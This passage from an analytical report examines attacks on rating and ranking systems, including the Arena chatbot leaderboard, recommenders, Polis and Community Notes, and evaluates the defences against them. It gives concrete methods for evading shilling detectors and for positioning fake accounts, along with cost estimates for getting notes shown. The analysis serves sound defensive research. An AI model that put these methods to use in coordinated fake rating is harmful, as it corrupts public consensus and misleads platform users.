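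In early 2025, Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard by adversarial voting. All the rank changes in these studies come from simulations.

### Earning trust and spending it

A reputation system gives more weight to raters who tend to agree with everybody else. Saúde, Ramos and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Reputation-Based Ranking on Multipartite Rating Networks*, studied one that repeats two calculations until the results settle:

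r_j = Σ c_i R_ij / Σ c_i

c_i = 1 − λ × (average of |R_ij − r_j| over the items that rater i has rated)

Here R_ij is rater i's rating of item j, r_j is the item's score and c_i is the rater's reputation. Ratings run from 0.2 (one star) to 1 (five stars), and λ determines how much disagreement lowers a rater's reputation.

Anyone who can see the scores can build a reputation by repeating them. Take a product with ten honest five-star ratings from people whose ratings of other items differ from the consensus by 0.1 on average. Five attackers give it one star:

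| How the system scores the product | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.67 stars | 3.67 stars |
| Reputation weights, attackers rated nothing else | 3.80 | 4.26 |
| Reputation weights, attackers first matched nine other scores | 3.65 | 3.63 |

Reputation weights help against attackers with no history, and a larger λ helps more. But if attackers first submit nine ratings that agree with the consensus, they look more reliable than the honest raters. Reputation weights then do slightly worse than a plain average, and raising λ widens the gap.

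Saúde and colleagues simulated such a reputation attack on 37,126 Amazon video ratings by 5,130 users. Their defense puts users with similar ratings into groups and calculates separate scores within each group. The target's displayed score, an average across groups, fell less than it did without grouping. With their preferred measure of similarity, the target's score in the largest group stayed the same because the attackers were in other groups.

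However, the attackers in that test copied overall scores, which need not match any particular group's taste. A shilling profile aimed at one audience might have joined that audience's group. The method also merges two groups whenever a chain of similar users connects them, so an account resembling someone in each group could merge them. Saúde and colleagues tested neither possibility. They used λ = 0.3, which keeps every reputation between 0.76 and 1, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems in which a good record multiplies a rater's influence many times.

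### Joining a group in Polis, or forming one

Polis, which Taiwan's vTaiwan project has used in public consultations, lets participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. The program records each participant's votes as a row of numbers, reduces the rows to positions on a two-dimensional map, and sorts nearby participants into a few groups. As on Community Notes, nobody specifies what the groups stand for.

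It uses the groups to find statements with support across the map. The group-informed consensus score is

product over all groups of (agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)

The score multiplies the groups' values together, so a low value in one group lowers the whole score. The added 1 and 2 keep a group's value near one half when it has few votes.

Suppose a consultation has a group of 60 people and a group of 40. Statement X gets 58 agree votes from the first group and ten from the second. Statement Y gets 40 and 28. Both have 68% support overall, but Y has the higher consensus score. Twenty coordinated accounts could change that in more than one way:

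| What the 20 accounts do | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Join the first group and agree with X | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Join the second group and agree with X | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Form a third group, agree with X and disagree with Y | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The accounts cast the same votes on X in the second and third attack scenarios of the table, but they change X's score much only if they have joined the reluctant group. To join it, they would first vote like its members on other statements. This is the same as the two-phase attack on Community Notes, except that the accounts target a group instead of a factor.

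The 20 accounts do more damage as a separate group than as part of an existing one. If they joined the second group and disagreed with Y, Y's score would fall only to 0.31. As a separate group, they can veto any statement they oppose, and their favorite moves up the list because all the other statements have fallen.

The experiments described above did not test these scenarios, which use invented votes and assume that the program sorts the accounts as the attacker intends. In practice, the map and the groups change as votes arrive, so a small bloc might end up inside a larger group, or its votes might redraw the boundaries. Polis also chooses which statement to show next, so an account may have to vote on many others before it reaches the target. However, participants can submit their own statements, and a large number on one subject could change which disagreements shape the map, though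 moderators can remove them if they notice the pattern.

### Where the resemblance to Community Notes ends

| System | What it infers | How an account's past votes affect its next one | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Viewpoints of raters and notes | They change how much support counts as agreement across a divide | Simulations on X's data and documented coordination |
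| Arena | Strength of each chatbot | They don't, unless a filter removes the account | Simulations on real votes |
| Reputation weights | Reliability of each rater | They raise or lower its weight | Simulations on Amazon ratings |
| Polis | Opinion groups | They determine which group it speaks for | Reasoning from the formula |

Arena differs from the other systems because a Bradley-Terry vote counts the same whoever casts it. An attacker therefore doesn't need accounts with opposing histories, or with any history. The attack works because the votes connect the chatbots' scores.

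Arena pairs models at random, which makes it harder to vote for a chosen one. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, promoting the fifth-placed model to first took about 66 battles for every vote cast. But Min and colleagues' attacker could also use battles that didn't include the chosen model, so random pairing does not solve the problem. On Community Notes, by contrast, an account that has already taken up its position can rate the target note directly.

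## What do the defences against shilling detect, and what do they miss?

Most defences against shilling rely on some regularity in the fake ratings. An attacker has to make many profiles, every profile has to rate the target, and a recipe or program usually generates the other ratings. Some defences look for traces of this process and remove the suspicious accounts or ratings before training. Others keep all the data and change the training so that false ratings do less damage. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the history of these defences a cat-and-mouse game, in which each defence stops the known attacks until somebody designs a new attack to get around it.

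### Statistics of a single profile

The simplest detectors calculate a few numbers for each user. One is the average distance between the user's ratings and the items' average ratings. Another is the user's average similarity to their nearest neighbors, since fake profiles generated by the same method should be unusually similar.

Both numbers can mislead. Here they are for four viewers from the earlier example, in which two fake profiles raised Emma's predicted rating of a film:

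| Viewer | Average deviation from film averages | Average similarity to three nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Fake 1 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Fake 2 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Finn (honest, ordinary taste) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Iris (honest, unusual taste) | 2.09 | −0.61 |

The fakes deviate less from the film averages than anybody else, because an average attack copies those averages. Iris, a real user, looks by far the most suspicious on this measure. Similarity doesn't help either, since Finn, another real user, resembles his neighbors as closely as Fake 1 resembles its own.

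Detectors often give more weight to deviations on items with few ratings, because attackers usually target such items. This weighting would make no difference here, because every film has seven or eight ratings. Real detectors also combine several features and train a classifier on labeled examples. Wang and colleagues describe newer detectors that learn the features with neural networks, and some that check whether a user's star ratings match the tone of their written reviews. All of these classifiers need examples of fake profiles, so they work best on attacks somebody has already seen.

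### Principal components

In *Lies and propaganda*, Mehta, Hofmann and Fankhauser (2007) wanted a detector that needed no labeled examples. Their method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which summarizes many variables with a few combinations that capture most of their variation. It treats each user as a variable and each item as an observation.

In this invented example, films A to D are popular, E to G are obscure, and the fakes are promoting the target:

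| Viewer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Target | Distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | | | | | 0.63 |
| Noah | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | | | | | 0.52 |
| Petra | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | | | | | 0.52 |
| Quinn | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | | | | | 0.63 |
| Omar | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | | | | | 0.82 |
| Rosa | | | | | 5 | 3 | 1 | | 0 |
| Fake 1 | 3 | | | | 2 | 2 | | 5 | 0 |
| Fake 2 | | 3 | | | 2 | | 2 | 5 | 0 |

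The last column takes four steps:

1. Subtract each viewer's average, which is 3 for everyone here, and enter 0 for films they haven't rated.
2. For each pair of viewers, multiply the differences film by film and add them up. This gives their covariance, apart from a constant. Maya and Noah get 2×2 + 2×0 + (−2)×0 + (−2)×(−2) = 8. The two fakes get 5 with each other, nearly as much as each gets with itself (6), but 0 with Maya, Noah, Petra, Quinn and Omar.
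3. Find the two strongest components. Each is a set of weights, one per viewer. The strongest has weights of 0.63, 0.32, −0.32 and −0.63 for Maya, Noah, Petra and Quinn. The next has 0.41 for Noah and Petra and −0.82 for Omar. All the other weights are zero.
4. Treat each viewer's two weights as a point, measure its distance from zero, and flag the viewers with the smallest distances.

The fakes covary closely with each other and hardly at all with the main audience. Such a small group adds little to the total variation, so the main components leave it out. (A third component would consist mostly of the fakes, which would then be far from zero. The method therefore needs the audience's main tastes to outweigh the attack.)

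Rosa is honest, but she rates only obscure films, so the detector can't tell her from the fakes.

The fakes could rate popular films instead. Fake 1 might give A to D ratings of 4, 2, 3 and 1, and Fake 2 might give them 3, 1, 4 and 2, with both still giving the target a 5. The fakes' distances would then rise to 0.47, while Noah's and Petra's would fall to 0.44. A detector that flagged three accounts would pick Rosa, Noah and Petra, who are all honest.

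Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, found the same weakness in real ratings. They ran average attacks with fake users equal to 5% of the user base and chose fillers from ever smaller sets of popular films. The PCA detector's detection rate collapsed:

| Fillers chosen from | MovieLens, 100,000 ratings | MovieLens, 1 million ratings | Netflix subset |
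|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular 60% of films | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Most popular 40% | 58% | 31% | 98% |
| Most popular 20% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Most popular 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cheng and Hurley (2009) had found a way around the method much earlier. In *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*, they designed an attack whose profiles had low similarity to each other, and reported that an attacker could easily hide these profiles from PCA and keep them effective. They also argued that recommenders based on learned models had looked robust only because nobody had aimed an attack at their particular weaknesses.

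Later attack programs were designed to make fake profiles hard to detect. Wang and colleagues describe some that train one neural network to generate fake profiles and another to tell them from real ones, until the second no longer can. Others test the finished profiles against current detectors before using them.

### Sudden changes in an item

A defender can also monitor the items. One detector measures how far an item's new ratings are from the model's predictions, on the assumption that fake ratings are extreme. An attacker can evade it by giving the target four stars instead of five.

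Shams and Leith's own detector watches the item's factors instead. With one factor per item, and ratings measured from the base level, a new rating r from user u changes item i's factor by

Δf_i = f_u (r − f_u f_i) / (λ + Σ f² + f_u²)

The sum runs over the item's earlier raters. The change is large when the rating is surprising, when the user has a strong taste, and when the item has few ratings. The detector processes ratings in blocks and rejects a block that moves the item too far from a reference group of users.

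These are the detection rates on the smaller MovieLens dataset when fake users gave the target four stars and chose their fillers from the most popular 20% of films:

| Attack | Item-factor detector | Prediction-error detector | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 86% | 51% | 0% |
| Random | 65% | 19% | 0% |
| Average, aimed at one group of users | 90% | 67% | 0% |

The item-factor detector did best, but the test excluded new items, which are the most exposed. Each targeted item already had at least 20 to 25 honest ratings from every group of users. The detector also missed attacks by fewer than 1% of users. Shams and Leith say attacks this small barely affect the item. That is plausible for items with that many honest ratings, but less plausible for items with fewer.

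As published, the rule raises an alarm only when an item moves away from the reference group. An attack that moved the item toward that group could go undetected, so the choice of group matters. Shams and Leith suggest using several groups or letting the choice adapt.

### Accounts that act together

Group detectors look for coordination between accounts, which statistics on single profiles can miss. Wang and colleagues describe several approaches. One connects users who rate in similar ways, converts the network into coordinates, and groups users who are close together. Another divides each item's history into fixed time intervals and examines the users who rated it in the same one. A third connects users who have rated the same items, removes the connections that look ordinary, and trains a neural network on the rest.

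Most tests of these methods use simulated attacks. *Discovering shilling groups in a real e-commerce platform* instead applied a PCA-based ranking of group behavior to real Amazon.cn users and reports that it identified shilling groups. But researchers rarely have a definitive list of the fake accounts on a live site, so it is hard to count how many a method misses or how many real users it wrongly flags.

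Group detection also makes attackers choose between a stronger attack and one that is harder to detect. In 2025, Mao and colleagues tested a detector of unusual item pairs against their own attack. Putting the attack's item pair in far fewer fake profiles made those profiles harder to find but weakened the attack.

### The cost to honest users

PCA flags a fixed share of users, however many are fake, so when there is no attack, everyone it flags is honest. Shams and Leith set this share at 10% while adding fake users equal to 5% of the real ones. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, PCA therefore flags about 99 accounts when only 47 are fake, and at least 52 honest users lose their influence even if it catches every fake.

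The item-factor detector caught all the undisguised attacks with a false-alarm rate below 10%, but catching nearly all the disguised ones meant rejecting about 35% of honest blocks. Even a 10% rate is high when attacks are rare. If one block in a hundred is fake, a detector that catches every attack at that rate raises about ten false alarms for each fake block it catches.

These rates may also understate the problem for people like Rosa and Iris. Shams and Leith simulated the honest ratings by drawing from the usual ratings of each user group, so few of their test users would have had unusual tastes.

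Losing influence is less serious than losing an account. Shams and Leith remove only the suspected ratings from training, so the site can still make recommendations to the people who submitted them. But those recommendations would get worse if the model no longer learned from their ratings. Rosa may also be one of the few viewers who have rated films E to G, and without her ratings the model can't recommend those films to other people who share her taste.

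### Making the model less sensitive

Ordinary matrix factorization minimizes squared errors, so a rating twice as far from the prediction has twice the influence on the model. Robust factorization limits that influence. One common method, the Huber loss, squares small errors as usual but caps a rating's influence once its error passes a chosen size. Trim learning, which Jia and colleagues list among the defenses, is another robust method. A typical trimming procedure fits the model, drops the ratings that fit worst, and fits it again.

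Suppose ten honest viewers give a film two stars and two fakes give it five. The average is 2.5. If ratings more than one star from the estimate pull no harder than those one star away, the estimate falls to 2.2. With 20 fakes, the average is 4.0 and the capped estimate is 4.5, which is further from the honest rating. The cap now limits the honest ratings because they have become the outliers. In many of the published attacks, the fakes outnumber the average item's honest raters, and this kind of protection can backfire under those conditions.

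Adversarial training was developed for classifiers, and researchers have extended it to recommenders. In one common form, the program repeatedly looks for the small change to the learned factors that would hurt the predictions most, then trains the model to do well despite that change:

choose F to minimize the largest value of cost(F + Δ), over all changes Δ no bigger than ε

This makes predictions less sensitive to small disturbances. But fake ratings are part of the loss that training minimises, so the model is still trained to fit them. Jia and colleagues point out that neither robust nor adversarial training had come with a guarantee for recommenders, so a stronger attack could still succeed.

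### What a certificate guarantees

PORE does come with a guarantee. Suppose a site normally recommends ten films to Emma. A certificate with e = 5 and r = 7 means that at least seven of those ten stay on her list if an attacker adds up to five fake users, whatever ratings they submit and however many films they rate. This holds even if the attacker knows all the data and the algorithm.

The method trains many recommenders, each on the ratings of a small random group of users. Each recommender votes for one film for every user in its group, and Emma gets the ten films with the most votes. A few fakes can't affect a recommender whose group doesn't include them. Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 recommenders on groups of 200 of the 943 users in the smaller MovieLens dataset. The chance that a group contains no fakes falls quickly:

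| Fake users | Groups without a fake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 47 (5% of users) | about 2 in 100,000 |

The theorem assumes that every contaminated group votes however the attacker likes. Guaranteeing that even one of ten films stays requires roughly one group in eleven to be free of fakes. This limits the guarantee to at most ten fake users, about 1% of the user base, and Emma reaches that limit only if nearly all the clean recommenders agree on one film. With groups of 500 on the larger dataset of 6,040 users, the limit is 27 fake users, or about 0.4%. Jia and colleagues write that the guarantee may vanish when fakes are a large share of users, such as 49%, but with these settings it vanishes at a far smaller share. Smaller groups raise the limit but reduce accuracy somewhat.

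Without an attack, the method is about as accurate as an ordinary item-based recommender. With groups of 300, users' held-out ratings included 33.3% of the ten films it recommended, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary recommender. On the larger dataset, with groups of 1,000, the figures were 26.3% and 27.0%. The guarantee also depends on vote shares estimated from a sample of groups, and the chance of a wrong certificate for any user is at most 0.1%.

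The certificate does not cover which films fill the remaining places. If seven of Emma's ten films are safe, an attacker promoting one film needs only one of the other three places. Jia and colleagues present PORE as a defense against attacks that spoil recommendations in general, and leave attacks that promote a chosen item to future work.

### What would they see in synthetic consensus?

In their main experiments, Selvam and colleagues did not run shilling detectors on the simulated accounts, so the answers below are mostly reasoning:

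| Defense | Likely result against synthetic consensus | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Profile statistics | Miss accounts that follow the model's predictions | Reasoning |
| PCA | Misses accounts far from the center and flags honest moderates | Reasoning, supported by its failures in MovieLens experiments |
| Item-factor detector | Sees a large change but can't tell false support from sincere support | Calculation from the Community Notes formula |
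| Group and graph detection | Sees little at first and more each time the accounts are reused | Reasoning |
| Robust factorization | Can stop the attack, but also discards sincere agreement | Calculation from the Community Notes formula |
| Adversarial training | Gives little protection, since the model still fits the false ratings | Reasoning |
| PORE | Gives no useful guarantee for a single note | Calculation from group sizes |

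When the model predicts a rating of 0.58, an account in this attack answers "somewhat helpful" (0.5), which differs from the prediction by 0.08. A contributor who only answers "helpful" or "not helpful" differs from it by at least 0.42. A detector that flags large deviations would therefore rank the fake accounts among the most normal. One that also flagged suspiciously small deviations might find them, although errors in the attacker's forecasts would make the ratings look more natural.

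With PCA, accounts at the ends of the axis would have large weights, as sincere partisans do. Accounts near the center would have small weights, but so would honest moderates, whose ratings a bridging system needs. The simulated accounts might still be detectable because they rated notes at random, much like the random fillers that PCA catches. An attacker could correct this in the same way, by rating popular notes.

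Robust factorization has a deeper problem, which is that it can remove sincere ratings along with false ones. The earlier note had 20 "helpful" ratings from contributors at −0.5, and five false ratings from +0.4 raised its score from 0.24 to 0.41. The fitted line misses each of the five false ratings by 0.35 and each of the other 20 by only 0.12, so dropping the worst-fitting fifth of the ratings would remove exactly the five false ones and return the score to 0.24. But five sincere contributors at +0.4 would produce the same errors, and the model would drop their ratings too, even though a bridging system is designed to find such unexpected approval from the other side.

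The item-factor detector has the same problem. The five ratings move the note's factor from −0.60 to −0.26, a large jump, but five sincere ratings would move it just as far. The detector also needs a base of honest ratings from every group, and this note has none from one side.

PORE would leave most of its models with too little data. Suppose each model used a random 1% of contributors and there were ten attackers. About 90% of the models would include no attackers, but about three quarters would also include none of the raters of a note with 26 ratings, so they couldn't score it. Larger samples would include more of the note's raters, but also more of the attackers.

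Group detection seems the most promising defence, but it would miss the attack on the first target note. The fake accounts take up their positions in the model by rating random notes, and two accounts that each rate 100 out of 1.85 million will almost never rate the same one. The first note they both rate is the target, where every honest supporter has also answered "helpful". They can be detected as a group only if they are reused on more targets. Selvam and colleagues consider X's check for correlated raters the safeguard that best matches this attack. People with a shared interest also rate many of the same notes, so a detector would have to look for accounts that keep agreeing despite their opposing rating records.

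## What protects a system that looks for agreement between opposing sides?

Since false accounts on Community Notes are hard to recognize, a defender can also try to make them too expensive to use. Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of getting one note shown as

C = c_m + n_v · n_a · c_a + n_v · c_v

- c_m is the one-time cost of training a model to forecast how notes will score.
- n_v is the number of ratings the attacker needs, which is the note's MRS.
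- n_a is the number of accounts the attacker must hold for each usable rating. It is 1 when anyone can rate any note.
- c_a is the cost of keeping one eligible account, about $3 a month for a phone number.
- c_v is the cost of casting one rating. Ten seconds at California's minimum wage comes to about $0.05.

Training the forecasting model costs almost nothing, so ten ratings cost 10 × 1 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50.

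This estimate is probably too low for a first attack. Each simulated account also made 100 ratings to take up its position, which adds $5 per account at the same wage, or $50 in total. The estimate also covers only one month, although X requires accounts to be six months old. But the accounts can be reused. An attacker who used the same ten accounts on ten notes in a month would pay $3.50 per note, not counting the cost of positioning the accounts.

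The model is more useful for comparing defenses than for predicting an attacker's bill:

| What the defender doubles | How | New cost of the attack | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| c_m | Publish less code or data | About $30.50 | Outsiders can't check the system as well |
| c_v | Add tests that block automated rating | $31.00 | Rating takes longer, so fewer people do it |
| c_a | Require older accounts or stricter phone checks | $60.50 | Some legitimate contributors can't join |
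| n_v | Raise the Helpful threshold | $61.00 | Good notes appear later or not at all |
| n_a | Choose at random who may rate each note | $60.50 | Depends on what happens to everyone else's ratings |

Raising the threshold adds too little protection for how much harder it makes it for good notes to pass. Five accounts at +0.4 could lift the earlier note with 20 one-sided supporters above 0.40. Lifting it above 0.50 would take 15 accounts and cost about $46 instead of $15. But a good note with unanimous, balanced support would need 33 ratings instead of 16.

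Only n_a can rise a hundredfold without making each honest contributor do more. If X let a random 1% of contributors rate each note, an attacker would need about 100 accounts per rating, so ten ratings would take about 1,000 accounts and cost $3,000.50. But nearly half the time, those 1,000 accounts would include fewer than ten selected raters. For a 95% chance of reaching ten, the attacker would need about 1,570 accounts, at around $4,700 a month.

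### Checking a note with people the system chose

Restricting each note to 1% of contributors would also discard most honest ratings. X instead uses population sampling as a second opinion:

1. Contributors rate any notes they like, and the program calculates each note's usual score.
2. X also asks contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed.
3. The program calculates a second score from these solicited ratings alone.
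4. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, X doesn't give the note Helpful status.

According to an unofficial copy of an announcement by Community Notes, the check tests for a significantly lower score from randomly sampled raters. Selvam and colleagues don't state how large the gap must be or how many solicited ratings the check requires.

Suppose 20 contributors at −0.5 on the viewpoint axis like a slanted note, and four at +0.5 dislike it. Twelve false accounts at +0.4 then rate it Helpful, raising its score from 0.18 to 0.41. X had solicited eight of the honest ratings, four from each side. The table compares this note with one that has the same number of ratings, all sincere and all Helpful:

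| Note | Score from all ratings | Score from eight solicited ratings, same penalties | Same eight, penalties scaled to eight ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve false supporters | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Everyone sincerely approves | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

The check exposes the attack with either set of penalties. But if the penalties stay the same, the honest note also has a gap of 0.22, because the model pulls scores based on few ratings toward zero. A fair comparison has to account for the smaller sample. Refitting X's model on solicited ratings alone should help, because X scales its penalties to the average number of ratings per note, and that average would fall.

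Chance can still block a good note. Suppose 80% of contributors on each side like a note, and 100 ratings give it a score of 0.42. In about 6% of random samples of eight, at least half the ratings would be Not Helpful. A larger sample would reduce these errors but take longer to collect.

X must decide whether to let through notes that have few solicited ratings. Letting them through unchecked allows attackers to target notes that the sample hasn't reached, but holding them back delays good notes. This affects many notes, since R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that the vast majority never receive enough ratings of any kind. X can limit the delay by requesting ratings mainly for notes that are close to passing.

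The protection also depends on how X chooses the sample. Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking* describes a tab that shows ten posts and is designed to get ratings from people with diverse perspectives. If X favors underrepresented viewpoints, it may select a fake account with such a viewpoint more often than a random draw would.

Not everyone who is asked for a rating responds. If 0.5% of contributors are false accounts that always respond, and only 5% of honest contributors do, the false accounts would supply about 9% of the solicited ratings. Sampling therefore protects a large program much better than a small one, because 0.5% of contributors would be nearly 5,800 accounts on X but only 25 in a new program with 5,000 contributors.

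Population sampling can stop a note from gaining Helpful status, but it doesn't protect a note that is already public. Coordinated objections lower the note's usual score, and a favorable second score doesn't raise it again. In principle, X could also require solicited raters to confirm that a note has lost support before hiding it, but this would keep some bad notes up for longer.

### Stopping the same accounts from being used again

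Accounts are an attacker's main expense, so reusing them saves the most money. Correlated Rater Detection looks for groups that rate the same notes in unusual patterns. X can drop their ratings, or recalculate a note's score without them and see whether it changes much.

Comparing accounts in pairs isn't enough to detect coordination. Suppose each contributor rates 100 of 100,000 recent notes at random. Two contributors would have about a 1 in 6,500 chance of rating three or more of the same notes. But a million contributors form 500 billion pairs, so nearly 80 million pairs would share that many by chance. A group of ten accounts that had all rated the same three notes would be practically impossible by chance. Real contributors have shared interests, so they would overlap much more often than this calculation suggests.

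X also recalculates scores without the 0.1% most active raters. If a note's score then falls below a set level, the note needs more ratings. Selvam and colleagues expect this to catch accounts that an attacker reuses often, but an account would have to be very active to qualify. In six months of ratings on political notes studied by Goyal and colleagues, 14,935 of 412,381 raters made 500 or more ratings. Most of them would fall outside the top 0.1%, which would be 412 people.

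The recalculation does more to limit the influence of sincere but very active contributors. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small minority of contributors supplies a disproportionate share of ratings and is more polarized than the rest. In its simulations, changing the pool of raters changed which notes appeared. Leaving out the most active raters reduces their influence but may also delay good notes that depend on their ratings.

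The minimum of four Helpful ratings from each side adds little protection, since the two-phase attack already has accounts on both.

Another safeguard gives honest contributors time to respond. According to X's documentation, revised in March 2025, every qualifying note waits at least 30 minutes before appearing. A separate model can't reject a note, but it can extend the wait to as much as 180 minutes if it predicts that the note will lose Helpful status. It uses the viewpoints of the note's supporters, bursts of ratings, and the ratings of other notes on the same post.

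X allows the model to delay up to 60% of the notes that eventually keep Helpful status. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a post gets about 50% fewer reposts if a note appears within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it appears after about 48 hours. A delay of up to three hours is therefore a moderate drawback, though it matters more for posts that spread quickly.

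### Giving more weight to raters who track quality

Community Notes says it gives more weight to contributors who are good at identifying notes that different sides will find helpful. Its 66% test is a crude version of this, because it either counts a rater or doesn't. Goyal and colleagues propose a gradual version called Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization (QS-MF), which adds one number per rater to the formula:

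r̂_un = μ + i_u + ρ_u · i_n + f_u · f_n

The new number, ρ_u, measures how strongly a rater responds to a note's quality once the model has accounted for leniency and viewpoint. With ρ_u = 1 for everyone, the formula is the one X uses now. If the viewpoint part stays fixed, the note's score becomes

i_n = Σ ρ_u d_un / (λ + Σ ρ_u²)

Here d_un is the rating after subtracting the rater's leniency, the viewpoint term and μ. A rater with ρ_u = 0 has no effect on the score.

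The program learns ρ_u from the rater's whole history:

ρ_u = max[0, (λ_ρ + Σ d_un i_n) / (λ_ρ + Σ i_n²)]

The sums run over the notes the person has rated. Σ d_un i_n is large when someone rates good notes above expectation and bad notes below it. The penalty λ_ρ, which is about 2.2 in Goyal and colleagues' setup, keeps newcomers' values close to 1.

Suppose every note's quality is either 0.2 above or 0.2 below average. If someone votes by coin flip, their Σ d_un i_n is near zero, so their weight falls to about 0.73 after 20 ratings, 0.35 after 100 and 0.10 after 500.

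Goyal and colleagues tested QS-MF on 45 million ratings of 365,431 political notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. To check first whether quality sensitivity is a stable trait, they split each rater's history in half and measured it in each half. The correlation between the halves was 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings and 0.89 for those with at least 500. The model can therefore measure this trait much more reliably for active raters than for newcomers.

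QS-MF needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the current model's accuracy. The test used notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings and compared each model's early scores with its own later ones, so a model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also have done well. Goyal and colleagues therefore ran a simulation with known note quality, and QS-MF did better there too. With 30% bad raters, its squared error on a standardized scale was 0.143, compared with 0.194 for the current model.

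They also corrupted the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 active contributors. A third of them voted by viewpoint, a third at random, and a third always voted Helpful. The learned weights separated these contributors well from honest raters, with AUCs of at least 0.95, but QS-MF only reduced their influence by roughly half. With 1,000 bad raters, the average weight was 0.48 for them and 1.00 for everyone else.

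In another test, 100 groups of contributors tried to hide good notes from the other side. Each group had 10 to 80 members and targeted the same number of notes, all with at least 200 existing ratings. The "protection" that Goyal and colleagues report is the reduction in squared movement of the notes' scores. Taking the square root shows how much less far the scores moved:

| Members and target notes per group | Reported protection | Reduction in distance moved |
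|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 4% |
| 20 | 29% | 16% |
| 40 | 39% | 22% |
| 80 | 31% | 17% |

QS-MF was least effective against the smallest groups. Their members each gave only ten hostile ratings, after at least 50 ordinary ones, so their reputations had little chance to fall. All the groups attacked from one side, so the test provides little evidence about accounts that imitate agreement between sides.

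### Giving more weight to predictable raters

Alimohammadi and colleagues object to judging raters by whether they agree with the final result. In September 2022, Twitter introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match a note's final status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a high enough score before they can write notes. A contributor who expects to be in the minority therefore has a reason to vote with the majority.

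The data fit this concern. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and the remaining minority raters moved closer to the center. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and their agreement with a note's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters also gave a 7.5 percentage point smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes, relative to other raters.

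But Twitter relaxed its definition of "helpful" at around the same time, and Elon Musk took over the company that October. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons don't show that Rating Impact caused the change in behavior.

Their alternative weights people by how well the model predicts them. The program first fits the usual formula and records the error of each prediction, e_un. It then calculates each rater's average squared error:

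σ_u² = average of e_un² over the notes that u has rated

Finally, it refits the model, multiplying each squared error by 1/σ_u². A rater whose average squared error is 0.05 counts twice as much as one at 0.10. A rater who consistently disagrees with the majority can keep their influence, because the model can predict that disagreement from their viewpoint.

On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. The median fell much more than the average, which suggests the method improved typical predictions but left many of the large errors. The test used real ratings and added no attackers.

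Goyal and colleagues argue that weighting raters by how predictable they are rewards the wrong people. A partisan who approves everything from one side is easy to predict, and so is someone who rates every note Helpful. A thoughtful contributor whose views don't fit on one axis is harder to predict and gets less weight. When Goyal and colleagues calculated similar weights from the election data, the weights rose sharply toward the ends of the viewpoint axis. Weighting by predictability may protect a minority from pressure to conform, but it also gives more influence to its most rigid members.

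### Can a patient attacker earn influence?

Under QS-MF, a reputation built on honest ratings would survive a few dishonest ones. In the example with quality 0.2 above or below average, an account that has tracked quality well on 100 notes then votes for five weak ones, rating each 0.4 higher than its leniency and viewpoint would suggest. The account's weight falls only from 1 to 0.91. If the attack succeeds and the model now scores those notes as good, the account's weight rises to 1.03, because it is calculated from the quality estimates that the attack falsified.

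The two-phase attack would build this record automatically, because the predictions its accounts follow already include each note's quality. Each account should therefore end up with a weight near 1, as an ordinary honest rater would.

Weighting by predictability would help the attacker more. An account that always chooses the answer closest to the model's prediction would have an average squared error of about 0.02, all from rounding. Alimohammadi and colleagues report an average of 0.106 for real ratings in the months after Rating Impact began. The false account could start with about five times an ordinary rater's weight, although mistakes in forecasting the notes' scores would reduce this. After five target ratings that each missed the prediction by 0.35, it would still have about four times the ordinary weight.

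QS-MF does more to limit what an attacker gains from a good reputation. In the election data, 99% of raters had a weight of 1.45 or less, so even very good reputations would only reduce the number of accounts an attacker needs from ten to about seven. Goyal and colleagues also suggest giving new raters almost no weight until they earn it, or giving recent ratings more weight than old ones. The first change would slow honest newcomers and delay scores. Either change would make an attacker submit more honest ratings, but at $0.05 per rating, another 100 cost only $5 per account.

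### Would more than one viewpoint axis help?

A second axis might separate contributors who share a party but disagree about, for example, foreign policy. An attacker would then have to predict another number for every note and position their accounts on both axes.

Return to the note with 20 Helpful ratings from one side, and place all its supporters at −0.5 on both axes. Five false accounts now support it. With X's penalties on each axis, the formula gives:

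| Position of the five false accounts | Note's score |
|---|---|
| +0.4 on the first axis, −0.5 on the second | 0.23 |
| +0.4 on both axes | 0.40 (just short of the threshold) |

A second axis would make the attacker's forecasting harder and would stop accounts that had crossed to the other side on only the first axis. But compared with a single axis, a group opposed to the note's supporters on both axes would need only one more account to succeed.

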